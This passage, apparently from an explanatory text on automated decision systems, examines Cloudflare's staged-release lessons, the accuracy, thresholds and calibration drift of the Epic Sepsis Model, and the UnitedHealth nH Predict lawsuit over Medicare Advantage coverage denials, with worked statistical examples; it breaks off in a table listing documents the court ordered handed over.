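Silent faults are harder to catch with a staged release, which stops a bad change only if somebody is measuring what goes wrong. Under Cloudflare's plan, each team chooses its own measures. A count of server errors would catch a crash, but to catch the old proxy's zeros, the team would also have to track the share of requests without a score or the share that customers' rules block.

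Cloudflare reported other network incidents that happened during the programme. On 22 January 2026, an automated configuration error caused a router in Miami to leak routing information. On 20 February, some customers who use their own internet addresses through Cloudflare lost their routes to the internet. Neither incident involved the bot-detection model, so they are weak evidence about whether the feature file is now safe.

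### Speed against caution

Cloudflare had sent the feature file everywhere at once because bots change their tactics to avoid detection. If an update arrives an hour late, customers are exposed to a new tactic for that hour.

The company had made a similar argument for its firewall rules, which block known attacks. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, explained that these rules skipped staged release by design, because attackers can exploit a newly published flaw before website owners fix it. In May 2019, fast release had helped Cloudflare protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. In July, a badly written rule overloaded the processors that handled web traffic across the network and caused a 27-minute outage. That rule was not urgent and was only supposed to run in a trial mode that blocks nothing.

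After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare said it would release firewall rules in stages and reserve instant release for responding to active attacks. The feature file was not a firewall rule, and in 2025 it still went to every machine at once. In both outages, staff also had trouble getting into their own tools. Cloudflare seems to have fixed the specific process that failed in 2019 without applying the lesson to similar ones.

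Cloudflare could have limited the damage with only a short delay. If it had sent each new feature file to 1% of its machines and waited five minutes before sending it to the rest, protection against a new bot would have arrived five minutes later, but the bad file would have crashed at most 1% of the machines before the system withdrew it. In the discussion below gucci-on-fleek's question, another reader suggested an even simpler check, which was to try loading each file before sending it out. This would have caught the November file, which failed as soon as the proxy loaded it.

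Both checks are less effective against a file that loads normally but makes the scores worse. Five minutes of traffic on a few machines might not reveal a small shift, and waiting longer is safer but gives new bots more time.

Cloudflare now says that near-instant release is "rarely necessary". It can still be worth the risk when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The December outage began during security work of that kind, but the urgent change was already going out in stages. A separate change took down the network. It only turned off a testing tool and did not need to reach every server within seconds.

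## Sepsis alerts in hospital records: a risk score with a fixed cut-off

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors and nurses can miss sepsis because early signs such as a fever or a fast pulse have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore run software that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis and warns staff.

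The Epic Sepsis Model is the most studied example. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, and hundreds of hospitals have turned on the sepsis model. Researchers and Epic disagree about how informative its score is to clinicians and whether a warning at a fixed threshold helps patients. The model had no bug to find and fix, unlike Equifax's server and Cloudflare's proxy.

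### From a record to a pop-up

Suppose Rosa is in hospital after a hip operation. (Rosa and all her numbers are invented.) Every 15 minutes, rule-based software collects variables from her record and passes them to the model. The model's first version, which Epic released in 2018, uses 50 variables. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (2021) that they include laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, other illnesses and past hospital visits.

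That version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The score runs from 0 to 100. If Rosa's total is −3.5, her probability is 2.9%, which gives a score of about 3. A new entry in her record that adds 0.8 to the total raises her score to about 6.

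A separate rule determines when the score triggers a warning. At two Houston hospitals, a warning pops up when a doctor or nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score has reached 6, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital also chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

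The model can't treat anybody, unlike the AI systems in Utah's prescribing pilots, which can issue or renew prescriptions. It helps Rosa only if somebody reads the warning and acts on it. Alert fatigue is therefore a safety problem, because clinicians who see many useless warnings get into the habit of closing them and may close a useful one too.

### The Michigan validation of 2021

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted patients as septic if they met federal surveillance criteria or had both a sepsis diagnosis code and measured signs of inflammation and organ damage.

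Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). For 1,000 patients, these rounded percentages work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

So the sensitivity is 33%. The positive predictive value is about 13% in the table, and 12% if one uses the exact counts.

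The study's headline figure was an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. HealthITAnalytics and other outlets confused the AUROC with sensitivity and wrote that the model correctly identified patients at risk 63% of the time, but at Michigan's threshold it identified half that share.

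Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that staff would need to examine eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they responded to every alert, they would need to examine 109, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe.

Many of the correct alerts were also redundant. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved a septic patient who had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 5 in every 1,000 stays overall, or one in every 38 that the model flagged.

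According to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic replied that those 183 patients "otherwise might have been missed". Epic said the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model and had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net". It added that customers can see the full formula and its inputs.

The alerts for the 183 patients are a benefit if staff would have acted on them. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's choice was within Epic's suggested range and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its onset differently.

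### What a different threshold would do

A hospital can adjust the threshold without changing the model. The middle row of the table below comes from the Michigan figures. The other two rows are invented but plausible for a model with this AUROC.

| Threshold | Patients flagged per 1,000 | Septic patients caught (of 70) | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 35 | 285 | 11% |
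| 6 | 180 | 23 | 157 | 13% |
| 10 | 85 | 14 | 71 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 finds 12 more septic patients but adds 128 false alarms. Raising it from 6 to 10 avoids 86 false alarms but misses nine more septic patients. No threshold in the table performs well, because changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better model can reduce both.

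Epic's own tests show the same trade-off. According to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, the positive predictive value was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%.

Which error matters more is a value judgement, and decision theory gives a way to write it down. Let *B* be the benefit of checking a patient who has sepsis and *C* the cost of checking one who doesn't. An alert is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

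*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A threshold of 6% implies that catching one case is worth about 16 needless checks. By that standard, Michigan's alerts are worthwhile if staff examine eight patients per case, but far from worthwhile if they examine 109. They also fall short if alerts count as useful only for the 183 untreated patients. This reasoning assumes that a score of 6 means a 6% risk, but the Michigan researchers found the model poorly calibrated.

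One threshold may not suit everybody who sees the alert, either. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest testing different ones for nurses and doctors.

### Learning from clinicians' own actions

Epic trained the model on past cases labelled with whether and when sepsis began. Singh said that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would spot sepsis, and Singh pointed out that they miss some cases.

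The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although an order mostly reflects what the doctor thinks rather than the patient's condition. Suppose Rosa's doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The order goes into Rosa's record and adds 0.8 to her total. At 2:15 the model raises her score from 3 to 6, and the next nurse to open the chart gets a warning. A researcher who later reviews the record may count the warning as a correct prediction, but it added nothing to what the doctor already knew.

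This problem is called label leakage. Kamran and colleagues measured it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They evaluated the same model three times, each time throwing out more of the late scores:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
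| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of septic stays, at least one sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, came before the patient met the formal criteria. So someone had already suspected sepsis in most of these patients, and before that point the model ranked patients no better than chance.

Leakage explains only part of the fall. The record also contains less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that much of Epic's drop came from having less data and the rest from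 relying on clinicians' decisions. The study covers a single medical centre.

Better training labels help only partly. Many newer models learn from Sepsis-3, a definition that combines signs of organ damage with suspected infection. But hospitals usually infer suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated is still labelled as not having sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), which surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, also found that the onset time under Sepsis-3 differs from when clinicians would want to start treatment.

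### A rule and a model in two Houston hospitals

Accuracy studies don't establish whether a learned model is better than the simple rule a hospital would otherwise use. A typical rule is SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), which a nurse can work out by hand. It triggers an alert if at least two of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count are abnormal.

Two county hospitals in Houston, Ben Taub and Lyndon B. Johnson, provide the largest direct comparison. They used a rule-based alert in one period and Epic's model, turned on in December 2022, in the next. A study published in 2025 covered 881,201 of their emergency patients across both periods. The two alerts were nearly equal in sensitivity and in positive predictive value. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found no significant difference in outcome.

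The comparison benefits from following alerts that the hospitals actually used, in the same buildings and with similar patients. But the hospitals didn't assign patients to the alerts at random, so anything else that changed between the periods could affect the result. At the 2023 rate of about 146,000 emergency visits a year, 881,201 patients is roughly six years of visits, so the earlier period probably includes the pandemic. Statistical adjustment for recorded differences such as age can't correct for a new triage routine or a nursing shortage that the data don't show.

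A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two alerts are equally good. The comparison could have missed a small benefit, but with this many patients it probably would have detected a large one. That result doesn't justify the extra complexity. A model with 50 inputs is exposed to many more data errors than a rule with four, and a programmer can say why the rule fired. Staff also have to keep checking whether the model's scores still indicate the same risk as they did last year.

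An earlier study at the same hospitals suggests why the model made so little difference. Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 emergency visits in 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 of them, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, a positive predictive value of 31%. The sensitivity was 41%. Both figures are better than Michigan's, but they include alerts that came after sepsis had begun. This happened in half of the septic patients with an alert, and the median warning time was zero minutes. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within six hours, the positive predictive value drops to 7.6%.

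Some of the delay may come from the alert rule. The pop-up appears only when somebody opens the chart, so if a patient's score reaches 6 at 2:00 and a nurse next opens the chart at 2:40, the warning appears 40 minutes late.

Other comparisons favour the model. Barey said that in Epic's own analysis, the model found about 10% more septic patients than SIRS while flagging 27% fewer patients overall. HealthITAnalytics described a 2023 study in which the model outperformed SIRS and two similar scores, but gave its warnings too late to be of much use. The Houston result means that a hospital can't assume the learned model is better than what it has, but it doesn't show that a rule is always as good.

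### Alerts with a team behind them

The best evidence for the first version is a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. Emergency patients received standard care, and for one group, staff could also see the model's warning. Patients in that group got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Barey said that they got antibiotics almost an hour sooner and lived longer, and that MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the warning on for everyone.

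This result is compatible with the Michigan study, which measured how well the score predicts sepsis. MetroHealth tested the score together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who had agreed how to respond to it. Even a mediocre score could speed up treatment if it brings a pharmacist to the bedside. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the model, or whether SIRS with the same team would have done as well.

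*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found a similar pattern in children. It compared visits to two children's emergency departments before and after the hospitals introduced a model (about 268,000 and 331,000 visits, respectively). When a child's score passed the threshold, a warning interrupted the nurse, and the team gathered for a short "sepsis huddle". The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. Even so, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and fluids started about 17 minutes sooner. The death rate among septic children fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but chance could explain that difference.

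*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled mortality results from 18 studies of alert systems of all kinds and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used one. If simple rules can produce part of that benefit, the learned model's accuracy may matter less than how staff respond to alerts.

### Epic's second version

The newest review of the evidence, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each hospital.

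Epic is right that the new version is better. Released in 2022, it replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

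To compare the sites, the researchers looked for the threshold at which the model caught 60% of septic patients at each one:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

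Michigan would have missed many more septic patients if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have received many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth's model ranks patients best of the four, but a larger share of its alerts are false than of Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who became septic within their first hour, who made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

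The number of alerts remains a problem. Staff at these sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) also found that a high rate of false positives may limit the new version's use, and that its results varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

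Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first. A hospital can apply this ordinary rule to the model's alerts, and in their simulation it reduced the number of alerts considerably. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a drawback to muting, based on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals where the model ran without showing its scores to staff.

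The researchers first judged the model by each patient's highest score, as most studies do. Its AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 it produced six false alerts for every true one. They then judged it hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

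The likely reason is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early. Suppose Rosa triggers an alert at 9:00, a nurse examines her and finds nothing, and the software mutes her alerts until 17:00. If sepsis begins at 15:00, staff won't see the alert they need. The added rule has made the system worse without changing the model's scores. The Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, and doing so would probably have improved the scores.

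As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### When the patients change

A threshold that suits a hospital's patients one month may not suit them the next. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said they were getting too many.

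In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against data from four health systems, comparing the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

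The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were wrong. The remaining patients were sicker, and a high score may have been right for many of them. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral, so even statistically sound alerts could have led overworked nurses to do the wrong thing.

No software noticed the shift and reported it. Nurses did, and the hospital had the authority and the means to turn the alerts off.

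Differences between hospitals can affect a model's performance as much as a pandemic can. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Positive predictive value normally rises when a condition is more common, as it did in the example of Maria's insurer. But the hospitals with the most sepsis also had patients whose other illnesses resemble it, which makes it harder to rank patients by risk.

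### When the data change

Developers usually train a clinical model on a data warehouse, a copy of the records arranged for analysis. Once deployed, the model gets its inputs from the live record, where the same fact may have a different name or arrive later. Programmers write rules, called mappings, to match the live record to the warehouse.

*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to keep a model's inputs consistent in a live system. The model, developed at Stanford, predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation, rather than predicting sepsis. Although the team mapped the features carefully, some still had different distributions in the live system. During the study, an update to the record software also changed its medication names.

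A renamed drug can cause the same silent failure as the zero in Maria's claims history. If a mapping searches for the old name, it finds nothing, and the model treats the patient as if they had never taken the drug. Stanford's model performed about as well on live patients (AUROC 0.77) as on historical ones (0.76), either by luck or because the model was robust. The study is therefore good evidence that mappings go wrong, but only weak evidence that this does harm.

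Slow changes can be harder to spot than a new drug name. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems after one large healthcare organisation put them into use. He included only systems that had not been retrained and still had their original thresholds. None kept the performance it had shown in testing. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients.

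An AUROC can't reveal this kind of drift, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Statisticians check calibration by fitting a line:

logit(actual risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

Here logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. Suppose a change in record-keeping doubles the odds the model predicts for every patient. The intercept becomes −ln 2, or about −0.69. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a patient whose true risk is 3.1% now scores 6 and triggers an alert. A hospital that checks only the AUROC would conclude that its model was fine, even though its nurses were receiving far more alerts.

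A hospital can't measure calibration until it knows which patients had the condition, and that information comes late because it depends on documentation. Kopanitsa found earlier signs in the inputs, such as more missing values and longer delays before data reached the model. Changes like these were more strongly linked to the loss of performance than changes in the patients were. The study was observational and covered four systems in one organisation, so it can't establish that the missing data caused the drift. These signs are still easy to monitor, because a hospital can count how many blood results failed to reach its sepsis model today without waiting to find out who had sepsis.

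## Medicare Advantage claims: a predicted length of stay and the end of coverage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer gets a fixed payment for each member and must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. UnitedHealthcare is one of the three largest such insurers. Since 2019, its reviews of nursing-facility stays have involved nH Predict, a learned model that estimates how long a patient will stay.

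The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that a model called nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement about when to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, denies this. Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His family and others sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

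### How an insurer reviews a stay

Post-acute care is the care a patient receives after a hospital stay. A skilled nursing facility offers short-term nursing and therapy, an inpatient rehabilitation facility offers more intensive therapy, and a long-term acute care hospital treats people who remain critically ill. Home visits from a nurse or therapist are usually the cheapest option. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

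An insurer paid a fixed amount per member therefore gains when patients go home sooner, though this doesn't necessarily harm patients. The subcommittee's staff acknowledged studies, mostly on data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care and did as well as or better than other patients.

The insurer can review the care before admission, when it decides whether to approve the stay (prior authorization), and during the stay, when it checks whether the patient still meets Medicare's conditions (continued-stay review). The main condition is that the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only a stay in the facility can provide.

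naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, does both reviews for UnitedHealthcare. About 1,500 care coordinators, all nurses or therapists, handle continuing stays, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them. A coordinator who can't tell whether the patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who can end coverage. If the medical director ends it, the patient receives a notice and can appeal, pay for the care or leave.

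### What nH Predict estimates

The model compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones, according to Potter. It estimates the length of stay, how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. UnitedHealth says these estimates help staff plan, for example by ordering safety equipment before the patient gets home.

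In an invented example, Walter, who is 84, enters a skilled nursing facility with a broken hip, and nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days. The estimate summarises what happened to similar patients. If it is a median, half of them stayed longer than 17 days, so Walter could need 24 days without anything having gone wrong.

How long past patients stayed is also different from how long they needed care. Traditional Medicare charges patients a daily co-payment after day 20, so some people probably leave around then because of the cost. Others leave because an insurer stopped paying. A model fitted to these records predicts when people leave, for whatever reason, but coverage depends on whether Walter still needs daily skilled care. The chemical reactor's programmers made the same mistake of treating one quantity as if it were another.

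### Two accounts of a denial

UnitedHealth's lawyers told the court in February 2026 that care coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a stay, but have the final say over those dates. On each review date, they said, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to the medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict".

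The plaintiffs allege that the defendants "wrongfully delegate their obligation to evaluate and investigate claims" to the model. They say the predicted length of stay determines when coverage ends and the physician's decision is a formality.

UnitedHealth's lawyers also wrote that medical directors have never relied on the tool to deny requests for admission, citing a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations. In the paragraph they cited, Druga made a narrower claim, that from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for a skilled nursing facility to a medical director. She didn't say whether the doctors read it. Her declaration is consistent with the lawyers' claim, but it also indicates that staff ran the model when requests went to doctors for a decision.

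The Senate subcommittee found a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 with a note that the coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the note was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

### How an estimate can become a limit

Even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely true, the model could still cause more denials, most simply by affecting when coverage is reviewed. Walter's coverage doesn't end until somebody reviews it. If the coordinator schedules a review for day 15 because the predicted stay is 17 days, his coverage could end that week. If she had picked day 25, he would probably have been covered until then.

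The number of referrals also affects how many people lose coverage. Suppose coordinators normally refer 100 of every 1,000 patients to a medical director, who denies half of them, so 50 people lose coverage. If timing reviews to the estimate leads coordinators to refer 300 and the doctors still deny half, 150 people lose coverage. Even if the grounds for denial are weaker in the 200 extra cases and the doctors deny only a quarter of those, the total doubles to 100. In this example, physicians make every denial using Medicare's criteria and never see the estimate. Some of the extra denials might be correct, since earlier reviews could find people who no longer need the facility.

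Staff targets can have the same effect. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter adds that this was naviHealth's target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

For a 17-day estimate, 1% is about four hours. Insurers cover whole days, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients, but it still puts pressure on individual cases. A coordinator with 20 patients like Walter has 340 predicted days and 3.4 days of slack. If one patient needs ten extra days, the other 19 must leave a combined 6.6 days early, at least, to meet the target. She can refer more of them to someone with the authority to deny care, which she doesn't have herself.

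A target like this also makes the records unreliable as evidence of the model's accuracy. If staff end stays close to the estimate, the estimate will look accurate. If naviHealth then retrained the model on those records, it would learn to predict the shortened stays.

The Senate subcommittee described one patient whose stay closely fits the plaintiffs' account. The patient entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019, and an nH Predict report projected a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. This is weak evidence about UnitedHealthcare, because naviHealth had other customers and, by UnitedHealth's account, started working for UnitedHealthcare only in July 2019. A single match could also mean the estimate was right.

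### Denial rates in the Senate investigation

The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff obtained figures from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers that regulators did not collect. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all kinds of care hardly moved, from 7.3% to 7.6%. The breakdown by type of facility is more informative:

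| Share of admission requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

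The ninefold rise at skilled nursing facilities happened while staff were running nH Predict reports for the cases they referred to doctors. But these figures count refusals to admit patients, not how often the insurer ended a stay like Lokken's, which is what most of the lawsuit is about.

The denial rates also can't isolate the model's effect. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose by more percentage points at the other two types of facility, where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict, than at skilled nursing facilities. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly, although it had used naviHealth since 2017. UnitedHealthcare also started from an unusually low rate, so even after the rise it denied a smaller share of these requests than CVS.

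There is also no clear baseline period before naviHealth's involvement. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, which leaves half a year of earlier data. The subcommittee treated 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests.

In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare also tested a separate model that approved some requests automatically and left the rest to staff. Minutes of an internal committee recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The committee attributed the increase to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the extra denials may have been correct. People still made every denial, so the test is good evidence that software can raise the number of denials even when it can only approve requests.

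UnitedHealth's files may allow a better comparison. naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admission requests in May 2023. If the reports had been influencing doctors' decisions, denials for skilled nursing should have dropped afterward. However, the government ended its pandemic relaxation of admission rules that same month, which could have raised denials. An analyst could partly correct for this by comparing UnitedHealthcare with an insurer that never used the tool.

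### The "90% error rate"

The most quoted claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90% error rate, comes from the complaint. Potter explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 stays. At those rates, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. The appeals reveal nothing about the other 99,800 denials. If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appealed denials that were wrong and *u* the share of the rest that were wrong, then:

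share of all denials that were wrong = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

With *a* at 0.2% and *r* at 90%, the first term contributes only 0.18 percentage points. The answer depends almost entirely on *u*, which nobody has measured:

| Wrong among denials nobody appealed (invented) | Wrong among all denials |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 40.1% |
| 90% | 90.0% |

Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make *u* below 90%. But sick people may give up on strong cases because appealing is exhausting, so a low appeal rate doesn't show that patients accepted the decision.

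A denial can be overturned even if the first doctor made no mistake. The facility may have sent better records with the appeal, or the patient may have got worse in the meantime. Appeals also sometimes fail even though the patient qualified. All these figures concern denials, so finding the error rate of nH Predict itself would require comparing its estimates with how long patients actually needed care.

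In Medicare Advantage as a whole, the share of appeals that succeed can be far higher than the share of denials that were wrong. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. (The complaint's 0.2% is so far below 12% that it is probably a measure of something different.) The health department's Inspector General had a sample of requests denied in 2019 checked against Medicare's rules and found that insurers should have approved 13% of them, or about 85,000 people's requests in a year if the sample was typical.

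The Inspector General's method is also the right one for nH Predict. Independent doctors would review a random sample of continued-stay denials without seeing the estimate or the outcome of any appeal. The sample needn't be large. If they found 13% of 300 denials wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which would rule out an error rate of 90%.

Appeal results can also improve if an insurer takes extra care only with patients who are likely to appeal and treats everyone else as before. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to end in an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. UnitedHealth has since described the tool as a proposal.

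### The lawsuit so far

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He kept only the claims that UnitedHealthcare broke the written terms of its policies and that it broke the duty of good faith and fair dealing, which contract law adds to those terms. The question is whether the company kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care.

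This makes the case narrower than the publicity suggests. Regardless of the model's accuracy, UnitedHealthcare could lose if the model replaced the doctors and could win if the doctors ignored it.

UnitedHealth wanted to start with only the named plaintiffs' stays, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. On 9 March 2026 she ruled on which documents the company must give the plaintiffs, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

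| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on nH Predict's design, goals and use | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
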